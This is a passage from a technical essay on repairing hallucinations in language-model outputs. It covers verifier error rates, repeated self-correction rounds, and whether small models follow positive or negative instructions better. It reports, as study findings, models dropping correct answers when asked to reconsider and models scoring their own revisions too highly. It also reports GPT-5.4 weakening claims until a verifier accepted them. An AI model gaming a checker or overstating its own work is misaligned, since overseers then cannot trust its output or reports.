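- *e* is the share of the draft's claims that are false.
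- *r* is the share of those false claims that the verifier flags.
- *f* is the share of correct claims that the verifier flags by mistake.
- *c* is the share of flagged false claims that the repairer fixes.
- *d* is the share of falsely flagged claims that the repairer makes wrong.

Of all the claims in a draft, a share *e* is false. The verifier flags a share *r* of those, and the repairer fixes a share *c* of the ones flagged, so repair removes errors from *e* × *r* × *c* of all claims. By the same steps, it adds errors to (1 − *e*) × *f* × *d* of them. Accuracy improves only if:

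*e* × *r* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *d*

The repair to Agnes Torvald's biography corrected the year but wrongly changed the textbook to an atlas. In this case, *e* is 1/6, *r* is 1, *f* is 1/5 (one of five correct claims), and *c* and *d* are both 1. Both sides equal 1/6, so accuracy does not change.

The inequality assumes that the repairer adds no other errors. But in the clinical experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct introduced new contradictions while rewriting. Such errors add to the right-hand side.

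The inequality means that repair helps as long as *d*/*c* is below *er*/((1 − *e*)*f*), which is the number of correct flags divided by the number of false ones. Mulakkayala and colleagues report these counts for their verifier, Qwen-2.5-32B. Passages that human annotators had marked as unsupported overlapped 1,206 of 6,921 claims, so *e* was 17.4%. The verifier flagged 1,035 of those claims (*r* = 85.8%) and 1,549 of the 5,715 others (*f* = 27.1%). Three in five flags were therefore false, and repair breaks even when *d* is about 67% of *c*. A repairer that fixes 60% of the real errors it receives could spoil up to 40% of the correct claims it receives and still do no net harm.

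That limit is generous only because the drafts contained many false claims, and it tightens as the generator improves. Suppose only 2% of a better generator's claims are false and the verifier's rates stay the same. Only about 6% of the verifier's flags would then be right, and *d* would have to stay below about 6% of *c*. A repairer that fixes 60% of real errors could spoil no more than 4% of the falsely flagged claims. To restore the old limit, the verifier would have to cut its false-flag rate from 27% to under 3%.

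Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition for whole answers. If 75% of first answers are right, a second pass raises accuracy only if it is more than 3 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times as likely, so a pass that spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one.

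The errors that better generators make may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) classified models' errors in mathematics and found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% for a more accurate DeepSeek model. GPT-3.5 also corrected a larger share of its errors. If factual errors follow the same pattern, *c* falls along with *e*, which makes the limit even tighter. Nobody has shown that they do, and a wrong date, for example, isn't obviously comparable to a calculation slip.

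One simple remedy is to flag fewer claims. The verifier in Mulakkayala and colleagues' system flagged a claim when it estimated the probability that the claim was supported at below 0.50. A cut-off of 0.10 would have missed 83 more real errors but raised 451 fewer false flags. The lower cut-off gives more accurate answers whenever *d* is more than about 18% of *c*.

### Deletion, substitution and rewriting

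Deleting a true claim loses information but does not create a false claim, so *d* is zero for a system that only deletes. The inequality leaves out this loss, so by its standard such a system can never do harm. If a system deleted all 2,584 flagged claims, the share of claims that are false would fall from 17.4% to 3.9%, but the answers would lose 27% of their correct claims, or three correct claims for every two false ones deleted.

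Mulakkayala and colleagues compared deletion with two gentler methods on their 916 answers. Source substitution replaced a flagged claim with the most similar passage from the document, and deleted the claim if that passage failed a final check. Rewriting asked Qwen-2.5-7B, which had not written the answers, for new wording, then tried substitution, and deleted the claim if both failed. Three judge models then looked for unsupported content in every version:

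| | Original | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Answers with unsupported content: Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Answers with unsupported content: Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Answers with unsupported content: Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

Deletion kept 64.3% of the text, while rewriting kept 80.1%. In all three judges' ratings, substitution ranked between deletion and rewriting at removing unsupported content, although the difference between substitution and rewriting in Llama's ratings was small enough to be due to chance.

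However, the judges flagged far too many answers. Human annotators found no hallucination in 176 of the original answers, but Qwen passed only 25.6% of these, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%. A judge that flags most clean text will flag shorter text less often, so deletion's lead may be partly due to the shorter answers it produces.

False flags also led the system to edit 83.5% of those 176 clean answers. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each answer it edited. Across all 176 answers, deletion kept 74.6% of the text and rewriting kept 90.0%. Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that some edits may have removed real errors that the annotators missed. The study measures *r* and *f* but not *d*, because nobody checked how many correct claims became false.

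Filtering the answers before repair kept the system from editing many more clean ones. A separate detector, a version of Llama-2-13B trained for the task, screened 2,700 answers and sent only 916 for repair. About 35% of all the answers were faulty, compared with 81% of those sent for repair. However, the detector missed 203 faulty answers, which were therefore never repaired.

### Correct claims rewritten into errors

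*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports the missing rate in an audit of a cardiology system. GPT-5.4 answered 160 clinical questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into claims and checked them against passages from four European guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the answer to fix the refuted claims, for up to three rounds. GPT-5.4 was therefore repairing its own factuality errors with external evidence.

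The researchers ran each question three times under four search settings, which produced 1,920 final answers. They audited all 606 flags from the first check. Only 284 marked a real error. Another 235 marked claims that agreed with the guidelines, 50 marked claims that another medical source supported, and 37 marked claims that followed a different edition of a guideline.

Many flags repeated the same claim in another run or search setting. After grouping the repeats, the audit followed 59 real errors and 75 correct claims that the verifier had refuted by mistake:

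| Outcome | Real errors | Correct claims refuted by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened to a more defensible claim | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the flag | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Varied between runs or settings | 2 | 5 |

GPT-5.4 fixed 38 of 59 real errors (*c* = 64%) and spoiled 15 of 75 correct claims (*d* = 20%). With this mix of flags, repair does more good than harm if *d* is less than 79% of *c* (59 divided by 75). Here *d* was about 31% of *c*, so repair clearly helped, even though more than half of the flags were wrong.

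The damage came from GPT-5.4 acting on the verifier's incorrect flags. The prompt listed each refuted claim with the verifier's reason and included an instruction to fix those problems. When the reason was wrong, no correct change could satisfy it, and GPT-5.4 often made an incorrect change or weakened the claim until the verifier accepted it. The final answers contained 49 genuine errors that the verifier still refuted, and the correction step had introduced 17 of them (35%).

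Masimov and colleagues conclude that the system cut hallucinated content by about a factor of ten, from 284 errors to 32 faulty answers, but the first figure counts claims and the second counts answers. If claims are counted both times, errors fell from 284 to 49, or by about a factor of six. Both counts leave out errors that the verifier accepted. For example, a cardiology answer might give the wrong heart rate as a threshold and pass every check. An internist who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts found 5 wrong. Adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274. The range is wide, from 95 to 963, but the verifier may well have missed more errors than it caught.

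Checking the flags with a second model would have made them more reliable. When GPT-5.4 rechecked them, it upheld 234 of the 284 real errors but only 113 of the 235 mistaken refutations. If the system had acted only when both models agreed, it would have acted on about 2.1 real errors for each mistaken refutation, up from 1.2, but would have left 50 real errors alone.

### Right answers abandoned

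Some systems have no verifier and ask the model to reconsider every answer. This amounts to flagging all answers, right or wrong, so *r* and *f* are both 1, and the outcome depends on whether the model keeps its correct answers.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, asked seven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions from a collection called BoolQ. They followed each answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." All seven lost accuracy. The table shows four of them, and its last column follows from the other three:

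| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11.3% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13.2% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34.0% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 58.8% | 68% |

Llama-3.1-8B changed most of its answers, and it changed right ones almost as often as wrong ones. Its final accuracy was no better than a coin toss. GPT-4o was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and was more than twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. But it had over five right answers for every wrong one, so it still changed more right answers than wrong ones, and its accuracy fell.

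The wording of the request may explain part of this. In Llama-3-8B, the model's internal confidence in the right answer followed almost the same path after "Are you sure?" as after "You are wrong," so the neutral question seems to have had much the same effect as telling the model it was wrong. When a model abandoned a right answer, the request to reconsider also tended to influence the new answer more than the original question did.

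Newer open models have the same problem. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested intrinsic self-correction in 29 of them. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. In a separate comparison on BoolQ, 11 models revised the same first answers under five different instructions, all of which lowered average accuracy. The neutral instruction lowered it least, and more forceful requests to switch made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

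Repair can lower accuracy even when a model corrects a sizable share of its errors. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and overturned only 5.4% of its right ones. But it had started with 2,921 right answers and 349 wrong ones, so it corrected 122 answers and overturned 159. Olmo-3.1-32B corrected a smaller share of its wrong answers, 20.7%, but its accuracy rose because it overturned only 1.4% of its right ones.

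Repair can also spoil correct answers even when overall accuracy rises. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points in mathematics but changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Its initial accuracy was only 17.4%, so a poor first prompt may explain part of the gain, as with GPQA.

Published totals often don't show the rates at which a model corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones. In the 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4's score on 200 mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after one review. Reitich notes that only nine answers were wrong at the start, so GPT-4 must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers and corrected between zero and nine wrong ones, but the exact numbers can't be worked out from the totals.

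A system that could predict which revisions will help could skip the rest. Zhang trained small classifiers to select which answers to revise, based on the first answer and signs of the model's confidence in it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the selected answers raised it to 86.0%. On causal reasoning, however, another classifier left Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy at 56.1%, when revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. These results are exploratory, because the surviving records do not establish that every classifier was tested on questions outside its training data.

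A yes-or-no question is an extreme case, since changing a right answer always makes it wrong. In a longer text, some edits do neither good nor harm, and having a source to consult should make a review safer. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested this for intrinsic self-correction of faithfulness errors, using five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model summarised 120 sources, such as news reports, novels and EU laws. It then reread each source alongside its own draft, looked for inaccuracies, omissions and unjustified statements, and wrote a revised summary.

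Human readers compared the results with summaries by people. The table gives the share of comparisons that the human summary won, so a lower number is better for the models:

| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 68% | 71% | 42% | 49% |
| Draft and self-correction | 64% | 69% | 44% | 56% |
| Key claims listed first, then one draft | 65% | 66% | 42% | 54% |

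Self-correction made the models' summaries slightly more faithful but noticeably less concise. Asking the model to list the main claims and their evidence before writing improved faithfulness nearly as much and informativeness more, without a second pass. The study gives no margins of error for these results, and a four-point change across 120 sources could be partly due to chance.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that the revisions dropped uncertain content and sometimes lost coverage, but the models scored slightly higher on informativeness after revising. These models at least did not ruin their summaries when they could reread the source, which is a much better result than the one on BoolQ.

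### Repeated rounds

If one round of repair helps, several might help more. Suppose the four rates *r*, *f*, *c* and *d* stay the same in every round. If *e*ₜ is the share of false claims after round *t*, the next round leaves some of those errors in place and adds some new ones:

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ(1 − *rc*) + (1 − *e*ₜ)*fd*

The share stops changing when the errors removed equal the errors added. Setting *e*ₜ₊₁ equal to *e*ₜ gives the long-run share of false claims:

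*e*\* = *fd* / (*rc* + *fd*)

This formula does not include the draft's starting share of false claims, so repeated repair leaves good and bad drafts equally accurate, improving the bad ones and damaging the good ones. A single round breaks even at *e*\*, so it helps only if the draft's share of false claims is larger than that.

For an illustration, take *r* and *f* from Mulakkayala and colleagues' verifier and *c* and *d* from the cardiology audit. The combination is artificial, since the rates come from different systems, but it shows the pattern:

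| False claims in the draft | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.4% | 12.3% | 10.2% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| 2.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% | 8.5% | 8.9% |

Most of the change in both drafts comes in the first round of repair, which removes almost a third of the errors in the poor draft but triples the number in the good draft.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, reached an equivalent result for whole answers. They start from the two probabilities in *Confidence v.s. Critique*: CL, the chance that a right answer stays right, and CS, the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. Accuracy after *t* rounds is then:

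Accₜ = Upp − α*ᵗ*(Upp − Acc₀), where Upp = CS / (1 − CL + CS) and α = CL − CS

If CS is *rc* and CL is 1 − *fd*, then Upp equals 1 − *e*\*, so the two formulas agree. Accuracy settles faster when α is smaller.

The researchers measured the two probabilities in one round of intrinsic self-correction and used them to predict the results of the next rounds. The predictions closely matched the results over five rounds for models including Llama3-8B and GPT-4 Turbo, on tasks from mathematics to HotpotQA, though the researchers did not run every model on every task. They also set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy always converged to the same level. With the prompt "Are you sure?", that level was below the model's normal starting accuracy in school mathematics, so each round lowered its accuracy.

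Constant rates are a strong assumption for factual text. Some errors are easy to fix and others are impossible, so the first round may fix the easy ones and lower *c* for later rounds. False flags can also recur. The dictionary that omits Torvald's textbook will omit it in every round, and a repairer that spoils 20% of falsely flagged claims per round has a 49% chance of spoiling the textbook claim within three rounds. TIGER, the image-description system, limits this risk by stopping after at most five rounds.

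A model's answers can also keep changing while the average result stays stable. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues asked models to reconsider their BoolQ answers ten times in a row, and GPT-3.5-turbo changed 81.3% of its answers more than six times. The answer a user receives therefore depends largely on when the process stops.

Letting the model decide when to stop brings another problem, because models tend to overrate their own revisions. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied models that score their own output, revise it, and keep the revision only if their score for it is higher. The main test was translation, where a wrong meaning resembles a faithfulness error. Scores ran from −25 for a very poor translation to 0 for a perfect one. The table shows by how many points each model's score exceeded a human rater's on translations from Yoruba, a West African language, into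 English:

| Model | First draft | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human rater found no measurable improvement in the translations, though they became more fluent by an automatic measure. One original sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes. GPT-4 translated it as four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored this translation −11. After two revisions, the translation still had these errors and the human rater still scored it −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

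This kind of self-preference lowers *r* in the formula from round to round, since the model flags fewer of its errors as it rates the text more highly. The evidence is limited because the models date from 2024 or earlier, one student scored 50 examples at each stage, and none of the tasks tested factual claims.

Accurate outside feedback reduced the problem. When a separate program marked the location, type and severity of each error, GPT-4 corrected "rats" back to "four-month-old mice" in its translation within two revisions, and the human score rose from −11 to −1. The program did not supply the corrections, but it had the correct translation to compare against, which a deployed system would not have.

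## Do smaller models do better when told what to write than what to avoid?

A repair prompt can give a model positive guidance about what to write, such as the year 1948, or a negative instruction about what to avoid, such as the year 1958. One idea is that smaller models gain more from positive guidance, while the choice matters less for larger ones. To support this idea, a study has to show that positive guidance outperforms negative instructions by a wider margin in small models than in large ones. Showing that small models repair badly, or that positive guidance works better for models in general, is not enough.

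No published study appears to have tested this on hallucinations. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) made a similar comparison, testing repair prompts on models from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.3 70B as each corrected its own faulty code. One prompt gave the error message and asked for a corrected function, while the others asked the model to explain the bug first or to reason step by step. The prompts differed in how much explanation they asked for, not in whether they told the model what to write or what to avoid. That smaller models do better when told what to write is therefore still a hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes from other tasks.

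### Wording and information

"Write 1948" and "Do not write 1958" differ in three ways. One is a request and the other is a ban, only the request supplies the right year, and only the ban repeats the wrong one. If a small model does better with the request, any of these could be the reason. Four prompts for the error in Agnes Torvald's biography separate wording from information, and none of them mentions 1958:

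| | Right year not supplied | Right year supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Says what to write | "Write only that Torvald joined the University of Bergen." | "Write that Torvald joined the University of Bergen in 1948." |
| Says what to avoid | "Do not say when Torvald joined the University of Bergen." | "Do not give any year except 1948 for Torvald joining the University of Bergen." |

Both prompts on the left ask for the same sentence without a date. Both on the right ask for 1948, although a model could also obey the ban by leaving out the year. Comparing the rows tests the effect of a prompt's wording, and comparing the columns tests the effect of the information it gives.

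It is already fairly clear that giving a model the relevant information helps. In the game-playing experiment by Aioanei and colleagues, for example, stating the fact the model had missed improved its next step, but advising it to check the evidence did not. The effect of wording is harder to isolate, because changing the wording usually changes something else as well.

The cleanest test of wording comes from Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They gave models 100 short requests, each with a requirement that a program could check, and phrased the same requirement in different ways. The positive version of one requirement was "Answer using exactly eight words". A "do not" version prohibited a longer or shorter answer, and an "avoid" version read "Avoid using any number of words other than eight". The table gives the share of answers that met the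 requirement:

| Requirement | Models | Says what to write | "Do not" | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact number of words | 11 | 49.5% | 39.0% | 28.9% |
| A keyword exactly once | 6 | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Between 8 and 12 words | 6 | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Data in JSON, a structured format, with set fields | 6 | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

Positive wording did best on the three counting tasks but worst on the JSON task, so negative wording does not always hurt. Even on the counting tasks, the negative instruction "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" scored 50.1%, about the same as the positive version.

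Much of the drop in compliance may not come from negation. The "avoid" sentence is longer than the positive one and puts the number at the end. When Zhan and colleagues wrote a positive sentence with the number at the end ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight"), compliance across nine models fell from 54.9% to 36.7%. The "avoid" sentence scored 33.8%, only 2.9 points lower. Ambiguous wording is also an unlikely explanation, at least judging by how people read the instructions. All five human readers agreed that one of the negative versions required exactly the stated number of words, yet the models complied with it 12.2 points less often than with the positive version.

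These results do not show that small models are more sensitive to wording. Large losses occurred both among the models that did best with positive wording and among those that did worst. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the study, hardly changed on the keyword task but had the widest gap on the 8-to-12-word task, at 24.3 points. The models were also writing new answers, not repairing old ones.

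### When the prompt supplies the answer

There is better evidence that small models depend more on the information in the prompt. Some of it comes from research on moral self-correction, in which a model has to avoid biased answers when told to. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that this ability emerged in models with 22 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, then tested models with 355 million to 70 billion parameters.

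One of their tasks asks for the missing pronoun in a sentence about a person's occupation, and the researchers counted "they" as the fair answer. They compared three instructions:

- The first told the model to make sure that its answer was not biased and did not involve gender stereotyping.
- The second told it to avoid perpetuating gender stereotypes about a given occupation.
- The third told it to answer with the pronoun "they".

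Even the vaguest instruction helped the models with 3.8 billion or more parameters, and the second instruction helped the smaller ones among them further. With the third, all of them gave perfectly fair answers, though the 70-billion-parameter model was already close to perfect with the second.

The smaller models' gains could come from either positive wording or more specific instructions. As predicted, smaller models gained most from being told what to write, which only the third instruction does. But that instruction also gives away the answer, and no version did so in negative wording, such as "Do not use any pronoun except 'they'". Smaller models also did better with the second instruction than with the first, which is less specific, although both say what to avoid.

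The models also differed in more than size. On a second set of questions about bias, the 3.8-billion-parameter model, Phi-3, did better than every Llama-2 model, including the one with 70 billion parameters. Liu, Xue and colleagues attribute this to Phi-3's safety training. The models below 3.8 billion parameters did not reach perfect scores even when the instruction contained the answer. The models also had no draft to repair, because the researchers added each instruction to the original question.

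*ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing how information and model size affect repair. Image-reading models from the Qwen2.5-VL family counted objects, read clocks and solved jigsaw puzzles. When an answer was wrong, the same model revised it using an expert's response to the same question as a reference, and a verifier checked the result. The models were repairing their own errors, which had already been identified, and an error such as a misread clock is much like a faithfulness error.

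When the revision instruction included the target answer, as it did in the standard version, the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters repaired more than 56% of their wrong answers on the clock and jigsaw tasks, although they had got almost no questions right at the first attempt. Without the target answer, the 3-billion-parameter model repaired under 3% of its errors. The models with 32 and 72 billion parameters still repaired over 94%, probably because they could work out the answer from the expert's response.

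This is a large difference between small and large models in repair. But both versions of the instruction called for a correction and differed only in whether they included the answer, so the result compares the two columns of the Torvald prompts, not the two rows. It suggests that a small model should receive the year 1948 itself, not just a document from which it could find the year.

### Why a ban can fail

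A ban on a word has to overcome whatever made the model likely to write it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measured this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 2,500 prompts that each had one natural one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana asked each question normally and then with an instruction not to use that word, and sampled 16 answers to the second version.

Rana's measure of pressure, *P*₀, is the probability that the model's answer would begin with the word if nobody had banned it. The measure adds up the word's possible forms, such as "Paris" and "PARIS":

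*P*₀ = Σ P(form) × P(the word ends there | form)

The second factor excludes longer words such as "Parisian". When pressure was below 0.2, the model used the banned word in 5% of its answers. When pressure was 0.8 or more, it did so in 44%. The ban still had a considerable effect in those cases, since the model would otherwise have used the word at least 80% of the time. A curve fitted to all 40,000 answers gives the chance of a violation:

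*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76*P*₀))

If this curve applied to Torvald's biography, and the model gave 1958 a probability of 0.9, a ban on that year would fail about 39% of the time. If 1958 was one guess among many, with a probability of 0.1, the ban would fail about 6% of the time. A ban would therefore work worst on the false claims to which the model gave the highest probability. But individual prompts varied widely around the curve, so it predicts the average failure rate better than the result for a single prompt.

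A ban also has to name the thing it forbids, which can make the model more likely to write it. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most probable answer under the ban contained the banned word. The ban had raised the word's probability in 27% of the 624 failures and 13% of the 1,876 successes, so the model still obeyed in nearly three in five of the cases where the probability rose. Part of the difference between the two rates follows from the definition, because the banned word has to be probable under the ban for a prompt to count as a failure.

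Most failures occurred because the ban was too weak. In 40% of failures, it lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1 but not enough to keep the word out, and in another 33% it made little difference. Backfiring was typical only at low pressure, where failures were rare.

Rana also checked whether the model failed because it paid more attention to the banned word than to "Do not". It did so in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this cannot explain the failures. Successes and failures differed only in the last few of the model's 28 layers. Rana replaced the activity in those layers with activity recorded without the ban. In successes, this raised the banned word's probability by up to 0.38, as expected if the late layers had been suppressing the word. In failures, it lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which means that the ban had made the word more likely through these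 layers.

The experiment supports avoiding the phrase "Do not write 1958", but not the larger hypothesis. Rana tested only one model, so the results cannot show whether small models fail more than large ones. Rana also left alternative wordings for future work. The banned words were natural answers, and usually the right ones. A model told to name the capital of France in one word without saying "Paris" has no good answer left, whereas a model repairing a biography can leave out the date.

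A ban may be weak mainly because it doesn't tell the model what to do instead. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) studied models playing people with a particular attitude to risk, which also affected their answers to questions unrelated to risk. Telling the models where the attitude applied and what to do elsewhere contained this effect in most of the 31 cases where it was clearly present, while a plain ban contained it in few of them.

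Evidence from programming is similar but weaker. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models followed over 99% of the instructions that matched their usual way of writing code, and 9.3 points fewer of those that went against it. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y" because a ban requires the model to suppress something it has already started to produce. This is an interpretation of the failures, and models were not given the same requirement in both forms to test it.

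### A small model that obeys bans

If small models were simply bad at following prohibitions, they would be hopeless at Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using a list of related words. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two models play it with 194 Italian cards. A description broke the rules if it contained a forbidden word or another word with the same root:

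| Model | Obeyed the rules when not told them | Obeyed the rules when told them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.0% | 91.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | not reported separately | 97.4% |

The four-billion-parameter model followed the bans in nine out of ten descriptions. It did better than a model five times its size when the larger model did not reason first. Letting the larger model reason made more difference than its size did.

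The contrast with Rana's results probably comes from the task. A Taboo player can describe a word in many ways, so banning a few terms leaves plenty to write, and the prompt also specifies a description of up to 30 words. The one-word questions left almost no alternative. Repair can resemble either situation. A model told "Do not mention the year" can easily finish Torvald's sentence, but a model told not to write 1958 in a form that requires a date has no easy way to complete it.

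Candussio and colleagues tested how well Gemma could guess the target from its own descriptions. Its ten most probable first guesses included the target 11.3% of the time when the prompt listed the forbidden words, and 17.0% when software blocked those words as the model wrote. They suggest that a model told what to avoid becomes too cautious and says less. In repair, the same caution would remove true details along with false ones, so a test of negative instructions has to measure how many true details the model keeps as well as whether it follows the instructions.

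### Negation in the repaired text

A negative instruction can also lead a model to write a negative sentence, such as "Torvald did not join the University of Bergen in 1958". That sentence is true, but it may be harder for a small model to check in the next round of repair.

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, tested this on claims from existing collections of hallucinations. GPT-4o added a "not" to each claim so that true claims became false and false ones became true, and the researchers kept 1,950 pairs after checking them. Small models then acted as verifiers and judged both versions. Half of the claims in the three collections below were hallucinations, so guessing would score 50%:

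| Verifier | Answers to questions: original → negated | Dialogue: original → negated | Summaries: original → negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.5% → 55.3% | 78.3% → 45.0% | 66.0% → 51.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.0% → 52.0% | 70.5% → 51.0% | 59.5% → 51.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.3% → 27.8% | 74.3% → 51.5% | 56.3% → 46.8% |

Negation reduced Llama's and Mistral's performance to about the level of guessing. The models also tended to label negated claims as hallucinations, which would make a repair system flag more true sentences. The largest of the four models tested had eight billion parameters, so the results do not show whether larger ones do better. The study also tested negation in claims, not in instructions. A model could misjudge "Torvald did not join in 1958" and still obey "Do not write 1958".

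Models also make errors when they write negative statements themselves. In *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation*, Varshney, Raj and colleagues (2024) asked three models with 13 billion parameters for facts about famous people. When the facts had to contain a negation, the share that was false rose from 26% to 59% for Llama-2, from 26% to 72% for Vicuna and from 42% to 60% for Orca-2.

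Some results in the same study suggest that warnings can work on smaller models. When asked to complete sentences such as "Saturn is not the second largest planet in our solar system because", Llama-2 correctly rejected the premise in only 47% of cases. The study tested four remedies: a warning that the prompt could be misleading, the warning with worked examples, a second pass in which the model corrected its own answer, and web search results. The warning with examples worked best. Search results made the model more likely to accept the false premise and invent a reason for it, so giving a model related information does not necessarily give it the correction it needs.

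However, the best remedy combined caution with positive guidance. It warned the model that a prompt may mislead, without banning any particular content, and showed it examples of good answers. This remedy, like every other except search, spoiled some answers on true versions of the same sentences, where Llama-2 had been right nearly every time. In most of the answers that the self-correction pass spoiled, the model had inserted a false "not".

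### How small models respond to feedback

Small models may also fail because they change their answers in response to any criticism. *MyMentorLLM* (Rizzi, Grecucci and Stella, 2026) simulated 2,100 psychotherapy training sessions. A model playing a trainee therapist interviewed a simulated patient and chose one of four diagnoses. A simulated mentor then commented on the interview's strengths and weaknesses and asked a question for reflection, and the trainee could keep or change the diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis resembles a faithfulness error because the interview contained the evidence.

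Feedback improved accuracy in five of seven combinations of model and format (text or speech). Both exceptions involved the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, which abandoned 12% to 16% of its correct diagnoses. Qwen3.5-9B abandoned 4.8%, and the other models almost none. Rizzi and colleagues conclude that weaker models may follow feedback without evaluating it.

In every condition except one, the same model played the patient, the trainee and the mentor, so the weakest trainee also had the weakest mentor. Gemma-4-E2B's results may therefore come from bad feedback rather than from a poor response to good feedback. A fair comparison would give all the trainees the same mentor.

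If small models do defer too readily, positive guidance risks adding errors when the fact it supplies is wrong. When a correct 1948 is wrongly flagged, a deferential model told "Write 1951" will probably make the change. If it were told "Do not say when she joined" instead, it would lose a true detail but not add a false one.

Jang and colleagues told their models not to repeat the flagged claims, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not measurably improve. They did not test a prompt that said what to write instead, so the result is consistent with the hypothesis that smaller models do better with positive instructions, but it is not evidence for it.

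Showing a model its past mistakes with the right answers can be seen as a form of positive guidance. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) tested this in *Corrective In-Context Learning*, using four models of six to eight billion parameters on 17 text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. Each prompt contained eight example texts, each with the model's own label and the correct one. The model then saw a new text with the label it had first given that text, and had to give the correct label.

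When the model's labels in all eight examples were right, it did about as well as with ordinary examples that showed only the correct labels. Once a quarter of the examples contained a corrected mistake, it did significantly worse, and its scores kept falling as the share of corrections rose. One likely reason is that the model learned to change labels from seeing them changed in the prompt. The examples gave it no information about the right answer for the new text.

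This result gives little reason to think the weakness is specific to small models, because preliminary runs with a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave similar results. Although the errors were wrong labels rather than false facts, the result suggests that a repair prompt should correct the claim at hand rather than list the model's earlier mistakes.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

A direct test could build on the four Torvald prompts. The models should come from one family, in at least four sizes, so that differences in training are not mistaken for differences in size, as may have happened with Phi-3. Each model would repair false claims from its own answers, as well as a set of errors that is the same for every size. People would mark the errors in advance, because a verifier that worked better on some models' text would distort the comparison. Some correct claims should also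 be flagged as false, to measure the damage that repair does to them.

Each prompt would need several phrasings of the same length, with the year in the same position, because Zhan and colleagues found that these details can matter almost as much as switching to "avoid". Only half of the phrasings should mention the wrong year, 1958, to separate the effect of a ban from the effect of naming the year. Another prompt would mark the error without giving an instruction about it, to measure how much a second attempt helps on its own.

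A fair comparison of positive and negative instructions must also use the same number of each. *LIFT* (2026), a test of instruction following in long documents, found that adding requirements elsewhere in a document hardly affected the strongest models but made smaller ones steadily worse. A long list of bans could therefore do worse than one positive request simply because it contains more instructions.

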